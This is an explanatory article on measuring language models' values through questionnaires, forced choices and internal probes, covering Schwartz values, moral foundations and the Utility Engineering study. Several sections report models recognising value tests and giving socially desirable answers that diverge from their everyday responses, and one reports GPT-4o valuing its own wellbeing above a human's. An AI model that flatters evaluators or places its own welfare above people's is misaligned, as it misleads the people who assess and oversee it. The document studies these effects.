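# The gap between AI systems' stated values and their internally represented preferences

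## What are the three ways of measuring a model's values?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Because people ask these assistants for advice and increasingly let them make decisions, researchers want to know what a model values, meaning which outcomes it favours over others and by how much. They can ask the model, watch what it chooses, or read the numbers its network computes while processing a text, but these methods often give different results.

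In an invented example, a researcher shows a model a survey item about a person who wants everyone in the world treated equally, and the model answers that this person is "very much like me". The researcher then describes a firm with a $1,000 bonus to divide between two employees, one of whom did most of the work. Offered a choice between $500 each and a split of $700 and $300, the model picks the unequal split. During this second exchange, the researcher also records the network's internal numbers. A formula fitted earlier on texts for and against equality converts those numbers into a score close to the midpoint, which indicates no clear leaning either way.

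A model's stated values are the values it reports when someone asks directly, usually with a questionnaire. Its revealed preferences are the ranking of options that a researcher infers from its choices, where "choosing" means only producing text that names one option. A single choice is weak evidence, so the researcher collects many and looks for a ranking that fits them. Decoded values are information about values or preferences that a researcher reads from the network's internal numbers, even if the model outputs nothing about values. The stated-revealed gap is the mismatch between the ranking of values a model reports and the ranking its choices imply.

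Anyone who can type to a model can question it or offer it choices. Reading its internal numbers requires access to the network itself, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, and the findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

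The distinction between stated and revealed preferences comes from economics. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy at given prices and incomes, without assuming that satisfaction can be measured. Economists later contrasted these revealed preferences with stated preferences, which are people's answers to survey questions about what they would choose or pay, especially for things that have no market price, such as clean air.

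### Schwartz's theory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Many of the questionnaires that researchers give to models come from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, a value is a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance from person to person and guides people's lives. Honesty is a value because it matters at work, in sport and among friends, while an opinion about this year's tax rate is too specific to be one. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups.

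| Value | Higher-order group | Central goal | A portrait that expresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Openness to change | Independent thought and action | Makes their own decisions |
| Stimulation | Openness to change | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Looks for adventures and takes risks |
| Hedonism | Between openness and self-enhancement | Pleasure for oneself | Seeks every chance to have fun |
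| Achievement | Self-enhancement | Success by social standards | Wants admiration for what they do |
| Power | Self-enhancement | Status, control over people and resources | Wants to be rich |
| Security | Conservation | Safety and stability | Wants a strong state that defends its citizens |
| Conformity | Conservation | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Follows rules when no one is watching |
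| Tradition | Conservation | Respect for inherited customs | Keeps the customs of family or religion |
| Benevolence | Self-transcendence | Welfare of people close by | Is loyal to friends |
| Universalism | Self-transcendence | Welfare of all people and of nature | Wants equal treatment for everyone |

The rows follow the order of the ten values around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values express similar motives, and one action can often serve both. For example, a promotion may bring both success and authority. Values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking success for oneself, for example, tends to get in the way of helping others who need it. The circle reduces to two axes: self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation. Schwartz supports this structure with data from 64,271 respondents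 in 210 samples from 67 countries, using a technique that maps value items with similar patterns of ratings close together.

Arranging values in a circle also yields predictions that a plain list would not. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the example of voting for a left-wing party. If such voting correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, then its correlations with benevolence, tradition and conformity should decline in that order, because those values lie between the two on the circle. Researchers can test a model in the same way, checking whether its answers relate to one another as a person's would, whichever values they favour.

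The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the ten values without naming them. Each item briefly describes a person's goals, and the respondent rates how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz asks how similar the person is to the respondent because asking how similar the respondent is to the person would bring to mind many traits that the portrait leaves out. The European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll, began using a 21-item version in 2002. Since its 2025–26 round, it has used a shorter scale based on a later refinement of the theory, according to *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes*.

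To score the 21-item form, researchers reverse the answers so that 6 means "very much like me", then average the two items for each value (three for universalism). They then centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean across all items. A respondent with an overall mean of 4.5, a Benevolence score of 5.8 and a Power score of 2.2 has centred scores of +1.3 (5.8 − 4.5) for Benevolence and −2.3 (2.2 − 4.5) for Power. Another respondent may also score 5.8 on Benevolence but have an overall mean of 5.7 because they rate nearly everything highly. Their centred score is +0.1, so Benevolence is hardly a priority for them. GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, prefers centred scores because attitudes and behaviour depend on the relative importance of opposing values. Centring matters for the invented case, too. Across 54,673 people surveyed in 29 countries in 2012, the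 equality item averaged 4.97 out of 6 and the item about being rich 3.10, so a high raw rating for equality is typical.

Centring makes each respondent's item ratings sum to zero, so the scores cannot show that someone cares a great deal about everything, or about nothing. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) argues that the discarded mean can be meaningful, since a person who rates many values as important may be more guided by values. Centring also changes what a correlation means. In figures the paper cites, Power correlates at −.57 with the personality trait of agreeableness when researchers centre the ratings, and at −.25 when they do not. Centred scores still seem better than uncentred ones for comparing a questionnaire with choices, because a choice between two options is itself a trade-off and does not show how much the respondent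 cares overall.

Schwartz raises the worry that self-reports might be lip service. He replies that value scores relate in the expected way to behaviours including voting, consumer purchases, choice of medical specialty and delinquency. He also cites studies in Finland and Israel, which found that people who present themselves favourably are no more inclined to report values as important. But all of this evidence comes from humans. Developers train a model in part by rewarding answers that people like, which is close to training it to present itself favourably, so researchers have to establish the link between its scores and its conduct from scratch.

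In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave models a 57-item revision of the PVQ, with three items for each of 19 narrower values. They put all 57 portraits into a single prompt, told the model to return scores from 1 to 6 without explanation, and centred the scores on the mean of that conversation. They ran each of five versions of the instructions 300 times. One version asked for the model's answers with no further framing. The other four told it to answer as a person with a given surname, a person of a given age and occupation, a character it had just invented, or a person who holds a stated value. The same model can therefore produce many different profiles, and any stated-value score is relative to the prompt used.

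### Moral foundations and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Schwartz's ten values cover everything a person might pursue, including fun and money. Moral foundations theory covers only what people consider right and wrong. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004, and it began with five foundations. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) describes them roughly as follows. Care is about the suffering of others, and fairness is about unequal treatment and failure to reciprocate. Loyalty means standing by one's group, and authority means respect for hierarchy. Purity, according to the theory, evolved from avoiding contamination and now extends to sacred things and to vices such as gluttony. Researchers call care and fairness individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and they call the other three binding foundations because they hold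 groups together.

The standard instrument is the 30-item *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ) by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). In half of the items, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone was cruel or showed a lack of loyalty. In the other half, they rate their agreement with moral statements, such as the claim that respect for authority is something all children need to learn. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, and each foundation has six items, so its total lies between 0 and 30. Two extra items are used to catch careless respondents, including one on whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals tend to score somewhat higher than moderates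 on care and fairness and much lower on the rest, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern.

These totals are simple sums that aren't adjusted for a model's average rating, so a model that rates every consideration "very relevant" scores high on all five foundations. A reader who looks only at the care score would mistake a tendency to agree for compassion.

A deeper weakness of the questionnaire is that its items don't group well into five foundations. If there are five, answers to the six purity items should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the loyalty items. The comparative fit index measures how well a proposed grouping reproduces the actual correlations, where 1 is perfect and .95 is the usual standard. Zakharin and Bates report that the five-foundation model reached only .824 in the original validation, which had 34,476 respondents, and that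 later studies in other countries also fell short of the standard. Their own model fits better and has seven foundations, separating purity from sanctity and loyalty to clan from loyalty to country. If the items do not cluster as intended in people's answers, there is even less reason to assume that they do in a model's.

Fairness is particularly hard to measure. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) argues that it mixes concern for equality (equal treatment and identical shares) with concern for proportionality (rewards that match effort and merit). Someone can hold both, so a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other. The paper's revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, was developed with data from 25 populations and measures the two separately, alongside care, loyalty, authority and purity. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions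 on intergroup dishonesty*, a study that used the MFQ-2, reports that it has 36 items on a five-point scale.

In the $1,000 bonus scenario, a model that awards $700 to the employee who did most of the work may be following proportionality, which the original MFQ grouped with equality. The PVQ item doesn't show whether the model favors equal pay, because it covers only equal treatment and equal opportunities. Some of any gap between stated and revealed values may therefore arise because the questionnaire and the scenario measure different things, even if the model's reports are accurate.

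### Reading values from inside the network

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers add to it. Activations are all the numbers the network computes while processing a text, including the residual stream.

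Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "she" can take in information from the name a few words earlier. The feed-forward part processes each position separately and consists of many small units called neurons (14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B). In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a function that suppresses low values, multiplies the result by its own fixed vector, and adds that to the stream. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how best to use sparse autoencoders, points out that neurons usually respond to many unrelated concepts at once. Researchers trying to locate a model's values therefore look for directions in the vector space as well as single neurons.

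A linear probe is the simplest way to find one. The researcher collects texts with known labels, say 500 that favour equality and 500 that oppose it, records the activation vector h for each, and fits a weight for every entry of the vector so that the weighted sum predicts the label:

score = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up the results". The researcher then tests the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it, because a probe with 4,096 weights can easily memorise 1,000 examples. Passing this test shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

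The difference-in-means method skips the fitting. It averages the activations over each group of texts and subtracts:

d = mean(h, value present) − mean(h, value absent)

When the texts are a model's responses that do and do not express a given value, the direction d is a value vector. Flaws in the examples affect both methods. If the texts in favour of equality also happen to be longer or more formal, the direction will also capture length and formality.

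Probes and mean differences look for something the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a large stock of learned directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M, with most z equal to 0

The number of directions, M, is usually larger than the number of entries in h. Training picks the directions that make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original, while either a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of non-zero z values small. The idea is that a body of text covers a vast number of concepts but any one passage contains very few. Each z is an SAE feature. To label a feature, researchers gather the passages where it is high, have a language model propose what they share, and test the label on other passages. Peng and colleagues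 argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to specify. They argue that a plain probe on the original activations detects a known concept as well or better, because the rebuilt vector has lost some information. Schwartz's ten values are known concepts, so the main reason to use an SAE to study them is that it may find something else, such as a finer division of universalism or a value-like concept that appears on no questionnaire.

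Steering turns from reading to intervening. While the model runs, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the output changes as expected, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the original direction has some causal influence on the output. If α is too large, the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical, so careful researchers try several strengths and check that the model still writes sensibly.

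### Three senses of the word "value"

A model may know what a value is. It can sort sentences into Schwartz's ten categories, or explain why power and universalism conflict. It may also express a value in text, by writing a speech in praise of equality or answering "very much like me" on a questionnaire. Neither requires the model to hold the value. Finally, a value may influence the model's choices, so that it is more likely to pick an outcome because that outcome is more equal, even when nobody has mentioned equality. Schwartz's account of human values includes this last sense by definition, since he defines values as standards people use to select actions.

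A questionnaire measures the values a model expresses, and the model could give the right answers just by predicting what a decent respondent would mark. Its choices come closer to showing which values influence its behavior, although if a scenario looks like an ethics test, the model may again pick what a decent respondent would. What a probe measures depends largely on the labels used to train it. A probe trained on texts sorted by the value they discuss may detect only the topic. One trained on the model's own value-laden responses is meant to detect the values it expresses, while one trained on its choices is meant to detect whatever drives them. Even the probe trained on choices may instead detect a feature of the options that merely correlates with being chosen.

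Steering can help separate these cases. Suppose the researcher adds an equality direction while the model decides how to split the bonus. If the model writes warmly about equal treatment but still awards $700 and $300, the direction affects what the model writes but not its choice. If the model switches to $500 each, and still splits the bonus equally when the researcher changes the names, the sums and the order of the options, the direction also affects the choice.

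## What do models say they value, and how stable are their answers?

Researchers give a language model a questionnaire by turning the form into a prompt and converting the model's output into numbers on the answer scale. They do both in different ways, and their choices affect which values the model appears to report.

### From a prompt to a score

A survey prompt contains an instruction, one or more items and the permitted answers. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave models the PVQ's portraits one at a time and told them to reply with only one of the six answer phrases. Because a model may favour an answer for its position in the list, they ran each item twice, with the answers listed from high to low and then from low to high, and averaged the results. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compares models' stated values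 with their choices, includes several wordings of the instruction. One has the model answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its current internal state. Another names the questionnaire and mentions that it measures ten value orientations, so a model that has learned about Schwartz's theory could work out which value each portrait measures.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compare three ways of scoring the reply. Suppose the options run from "A. Very important" to "D. Not at all important". The token method looks only at the next token. It takes the raw score l that the network assigns to each option letter and converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

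p(option i) = exp(l_i) / [exp(l_A) + exp(l_B) + exp(l_C) + exp(l_D)]

The sequence method scores the whole answer, including the words after the letter. It gives each option a probability proportional to 1/perplexity, where perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. In the text method, the researcher has the model write its answer N times, and an option that appears n times gets the probability p = n/N.

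All three methods can mislead. Some models put most of their probability on "A" with a space in front, which is a different token from "A" alone. Shen and colleagues found that reading the wrong token can change the apparent answer to more than half of the questions. The text method can miss minority answers. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a temperature of 0.7 favours the likelier tokens, so an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples.

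Token probabilities also allow finer scores. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, multiplied each of a model's three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. If a model gives a 70% probability to a rating of 3, 20% to 4 and 10% to 2, its score is 3.1. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so for most of the models he tested, Kirgis averaged ten answers instead.

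### What models report

Song and colleagues gave the 40-item PVQ to eight open-weight models, most of them released in 2025, with between 4 and 235 billion parameters. The table gives some of the models' scores on the scale from 1 to 6, before centring.

| Model | Mean of all ten values | Benevolence | Universalism | Self-direction | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.2 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
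| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.5 | 4.75 | 4.42 | 3.50 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 4.1 | 6.00 | 5.58 | 6.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 5.3 | 6.00 | 5.25 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.7 | 2.12 | 2.67 | 2.62 | 1.38 | 1.00 |

Benevolence, universalism or self-direction ranks first in all eight models, though in Qwen 3 30B other values tie for first. Power ranks last in seven models and close to last in GPT-OSS 120B. Centring each model's scores on its own mean changes the comparison between models. Qwen 2.5 7B rates universalism at only 2.67, which is well above its mean, while Qwen 3 30B rates it at 5.25, which is slightly below its mean.

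People also tend to put benevolence first and power last, so models have roughly the human profile, but they reject power more strongly. In Rozen and colleagues' human data, power over other people has a centred score of −1.40. Every model for which they list scores rated it lower, in one case at −2.98. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but they already had this profile.

Models' MFQ scores should be compared with a human baseline for the same reason. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports mean scores from 1,282 Norwegians of 26.7 for care, 27.0 for fairness, 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity, on a scale from 6 to 36. Subtracting 6 converts these to the usual scale of 0 to 30 and gives 20.7 for care and 14.0 for purity, close to the averages for American moderates. A model that scores highest on care and fairness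 is therefore unremarkable unless the gap between those two foundations and the other three is wider than it is in people.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to the same models in six languages. In English, the models scored lower on loyalty and authority than on care, but their profile of scores changed with the language. The comparison of individual languages is provisional because it still rests partly on an earlier set of languages. The paper also treats the MFQ as a supplementary check rather than direct evidence of a model's moral orientation.

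Kirgis compares models with people more fully, using the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each vignette describes one violation, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and the respondent rates how wrong it is from 0 to 4. He gave 116 of them to 21 models, the newest of which were 2025 models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than a nationally representative sample of Americans did. They judged violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, and differed most from people on loyalty. Kirgis suggests this is because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but he did not test this explanation. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

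### When the answers form a circle

Schwartz's theory also predicts which values go together in the same person. Rozen and colleagues tested whether answers from six now-superseded models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1, follow this pattern.

Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the 19 values in an order that correlated with the human ranking at above 0.8. GPT-4 without any framing was the clear exception. It ranked obedience to rules first, while people rank it 16th, and it ranked caring for the people close to oneself 18th, while people rank that first.

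To compare the models' values with the human circle, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the 300 runs of a prompt. They then drew a flat map in which strongly correlated values lie close together, rotated and shifted it to fit a map based on 53,472 people, and added up the squared distances between matching points. A total of 0 would be a perfect fit. With plain instructions at temperature 0, GPT-4 scored 0.92 and Gemini 1.0 Pro 0.87, so neither came near the human circle. One reason is that each model gave nearly the same answers in all 300 runs, which left too little variation to measure correlations well.

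Value anchoring varies the answers by ending the instructions with "Answer as a person that is" and a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws", which changes from run to run. With anchoring, GPT-4's misfit fell to 0.23 and Gemini's to 0.11. In five of the six models, the scores followed a wave around the circle, with the anchored value highest, its neighbours nearly as high and the values opposite it lowest. The prompt mentions only one value, so the rest of the pattern must have come from the models.

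Rozen and colleagues call anchoring the most effective prompt, but in their results other prompts sometimes did equally well. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4 scored 0.22 both with an anchor and with a character it had invented, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.11 with an anchor and 0.12 with only a surname. Prompts seem to work when they produce respondents who differ from one another in a coherent way.

The researchers conclude that the models have an implicit understanding of how human values relate. That conclusion is about knowledge of human values. The circle can't show that a model has priorities of its own, because the researchers chose the leading value in every anchored run. Part of the structure may also come from the wording of the items. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) recovered Schwartz's dimensions from embeddings (vectors that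 represent a text's meaning) of the 57 portraits, without anyone answering the questionnaire.

### Changing the format of the question

If a model has settled values, its answer shouldn't depend on whether an option is labelled "A" or "D". Shen and colleagues tested this on models from 2024 or earlier, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll. They asked the questions in three ways: alone, followed by the opening words of a reply for the model to complete, and preceded by a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the option labels, and replaced the letters with digits.

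They measured how often the top answer changed and how far the probabilities moved. The second measure catches shifts that the first misses. If the probabilities of two options go from 10% and 90% to 40% and 60%, the top answer stays the same, but the model is much less decided. Both measures showed large changes under all three scoring methods. The sequence method was the most stable overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Models that were sensitive to the prompt also tended to be sensitive to the labels, so averaging over several prompts while keeping the labels fixed leaves much of the instability.

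A scoring method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative, so Shen and colleagues also checked whether reported values predict how a model rates actions. For example, one scenario for the question of how important family is has a spouse suggesting that their elderly parents move in. The model separately rates two responses, preparing a room and proposing a nearby assisted living facility. In most cases, the correlation between reported values and action ratings was between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some smaller models it was negative or not significant. A correlation of 0.3 means that the reported values account for about 9% of the variation in the ratings.

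The scenarios may explain some of this weakness. GPT-4-turbo wrote them, GPT-4 filtered them, and the researchers didn't check them all. Someone who cares deeply about family could well prefer the assisted living facility, and a mislabelled action would lower the correlation even if the model's reports were accurate.

### Questionnaires against everyday requests

Song and colleagues wanted to know whether PVQ scores describe how a model responds to ordinary users. They used a dataset called Value Portrait, which has 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible responses. Its creators had 681 people fill in a questionnaire and rate how similar each response was to their own thinking. If people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with a response, that response received a benevolence tag. A model's score for a value is then the average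 log-probability it assigns to responses with that tag:

score(value) = average over queries of [average of log P(response | query) over the tagged responses]

Across the eight models, the value rankings from the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74. The rankings from everyday responses correlated with these at only 0.31 and 0.28, respectively. The correlation between everyday responses and the 40-item version ranged from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower and power ranked higher in everyday responses than on the 40-item version.

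Items meant to measure the same value also stopped producing similar results. On the 40-item PVQ, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with about 23% expected by chance. In the everyday responses, it explained no more variation than expected by chance. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistency on the questionnaire doesn't come from stable dispositions.

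Song and colleagues held back some of the human participants and showed that their questionnaire profiles predicted which responses they identified with. The questionnaire and responses are therefore linked in people, which counters the objection that the two methods simply measure different things. But these participants rated how similar a response was to their own thinking, which is another self-report, and no one measured how likely they were to write it.

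Response length could also distort the main score, which adds up the log-probabilities of every token and so is almost always lower for longer responses. If the responses tagged with hedonism were long, hedonism would score lower in every model, whatever the model's values. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token, and the questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly more than with the everyday responses, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the correlation would also be low if the probabilities of prewritten responses were a noisy measure of a model's values, and noise would explain the inconsistency between items as well as unstable dispositions would. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the questionnaires as a guide to everyday responses, but weaker reason to trust the probabilities as a measure of values.

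### Why the answers shift, and why they flatter

Sensitivity to wording is the simplest explanation for unstable answers. A model predicts text from everything in the prompt, including parts a person would ignore. Telling the model who is answering has an especially large effect. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to models with and without assigned characters. One character raised authority and purity scores, and another lowered scores on all five foundations. Song and colleagues found that when models answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) as an older or a left-wing person, their scores moved in much the same direction as those of such people in the European Social Survey. Across all the groups tested, the shifts were about three times as large as the human differences. The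 everyday responses showed no coherent shift, which suggests that the models were applying a stereotype where the questionnaire items made that easy.

Models' answers can also look more consistent when the models recognise the test. Song and colleagues showed models an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured that value. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.68 for the 40-item PVQ and 0.10 for the everyday responses. When the researchers rewrote questionnaire items to make it less obvious which value they measured, the models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent, so at least part of the original consistency came from the wording.

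A model that can identify what a survey item measures can also identify which answer people approve of. Psychologists call the tendency to give that answer social desirability bias. In a 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues found a human-like version of this bias in models' answers to surveys of the Big Five, a set of personality traits that includes agreeableness and neuroticism. Their paper is the standard early reference on the bias in models, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also cites it.

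Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found the same bias in nine later models. They assigned each model characters with known personality profiles, so they could compare its answers with those profiles. On ordinary rating scales, the bias was consistently large. They then built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of equally flattering statements about different traits, and asked the model which statement in each pair fitted better and by how much. This greatly reduced the bias and largely preserved the assigned profiles. The study covers only personality, and the correction may not work as well for values, because it is harder to find a statement about power that sounds as good as one about benevolence.

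The bias could come from the text that models learn from, since people present themselves favourably in writing, or from the models' later training as assistants. Assistant training could produce answers that people approve of in an assistant but would find odd in a person. GPT-4's unframed ranking fits this pattern, with obedience to rules first and care for close others near the bottom, since an assistant has rules to follow and no family. GPT-OSS 120B's low scores for achievement (1.38), hedonism (1.50) and stimulation (1.33) fit it too. Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to cluster together, as they would if the developer's training shaped their answers, but he says his study can't establish the cause.

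Shen and colleagues included several models that had been trained only to continue text, which can be compared with their assistant versions. Changing the prompt altered the top answer more often in most of the text-continuation models than in their assistant versions, even though the underlying probabilities moved less. Their options were nearly tied to begin with, so a small shift was enough to change the top answer. Assistant training appears to make models commit more firmly to one answer, but this comparison doesn't show whether it also makes that answer more flattering.

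### The structure that survives

The answers are still not random. Rozen and colleagues found no significant difference when they gave the Llama models the portraits one at a time instead of all at once. In Song and colleagues' data, the low score for power recurs across developers, model sizes and both orders of the answer scale. The correlation of 0.74 between the two versions of the PVQ also indicates some stability, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the short version shares many of its portraits with the long one.

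The best evidence comes from the models' everyday responses. Benevolence scores highest in seven of the eight models and second highest in GPT-OSS 120B, and universalism is among the top three in seven. Models' questionnaire answers also tend to favour these values, but here the models had no rating scale and little in the text to reveal what was being measured. The length or style of the tagged responses could still have affected the result, but it is hard to explain the result as models recognising a test and giving the approved answer.

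Power, by contrast, ranks last in Qwen 3 30B's answers to the 40-item PVQ but third in its everyday responses. A low score for power may therefore largely reflect what an assistant has learned to say about itself, while a high score for benevolence has some support outside the questionnaire. Differences in the middle of the ranking are even less reliable. If a study using one prompt and one answer order finds that a model puts security slightly above tradition, reversing the answer scale could swap them.

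## How are preferences inferred from a model's choices?

Researchers usually infer a model's revealed preferences by having it choose between pairs of options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 500 possible outcomes. They concluded that language models have value systems, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable.

### From pairs of options to utilities

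Each outcome is a short sentence, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researcher puts two of them in a prompt as options A and B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and permits only the answer "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, because the model can't answer that it has no preference. The researcher asks the question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the answers vary, then swaps the options and asks again.

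Suppose a model picks the kayak in all ten trials when it is option A, but in only four of ten when it is option B. Averaging the two orders gives the kayak 70%. If another model always answers "A", each outcome gets 100% in one order and 0% in the other, so the average is 50% and the model counts as indifferent.

A list of 500 outcomes contains almost 125,000 pairs, which is too many to ask a model about. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs, fit rough utilities to the model's answers, and then concentrate on pairs that look nearly tied and on outcomes they have rarely compared. Pairs with an obvious answer, such as $10 and an asteroid impact, would add very little information.

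A utility is a number fitted to each option so that differences between the numbers predict the choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, the study uses a Thurstonian model, in which an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next. Each option x has a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μx and variance σx². On each occasion, the Thurstonian model draws one utility for x and one for y, independently, and predicts that the language model picks the option with the higher draw. The difference between the draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², so

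P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the square root equals 1 and the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances are 2, the square root equals 2 and the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%. If the two means are equal, the probability is always 50%.

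A computer then searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded percentages. The predictions depend only on differences between options, so adding 5 to every mean would not change them. A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning.

The search returns numbers even if the choices are inconsistent. Suppose a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. No three numbers can reproduce this cycle, because the kayak's number would have to be both larger and smaller than the parrot's. Researchers therefore check how well the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fitting.

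### What *Utility Engineering* found

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B among the most capable. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models chose more decisively, and swapping the order of the options changed their answers less often. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The utilities also predicted the left-out comparisons more accurately in larger models.

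The researchers then looked at gambles. If a model's utility is 2 for receiving $100 and 0 for receiving nothing, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 1. More capable models came closer to satisfying this expected-utility property, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

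Larger models also tended to value situations for what they lead to. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. The value of the endings explained a model's utilities for the starting states better as model size increased. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

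These results show that the choices have an order, but not where it comes from. A model that had only learned which outcomes people generally prefer, and chose by that, would also avoid cycles and discount unlikely prizes. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data explains why the utilities of more capable models resemble one another.

One experiment tested whether the fitted utilities also predict a model's answers to open questions. The researchers asked, for example, which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the painting with the highest utility. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear probes on the models' activations also predicted the fitted utilities.

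The study became known mainly for its exchange rates between lives. For each country X, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives there:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

"Utility Engineering" calculates how many lives in one country have the same utility to a model as a given number in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

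A modest preference can produce an exchange rate of ten to one, so the rate doesn't mean that GPT-4o picked Japan ten times as often. Suppose that a is 0.25 for both countries, so that utility rises slowly with the number of lives. A ten-to-one rate then requires a utility gap of 0.25 × ln(10), or about 0.58. With variances of 0.5, the model would pick Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives 72% of the time.

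The prompt's wording also matters, because a question about an "implied state of the world" might lead a model to treat each option as news. News that ten people survived an illness in a country with poor hospitals could imply more progress than the same news from a rich country. This might explain some of the ranking, but hardly the gap between Japan and the United States.

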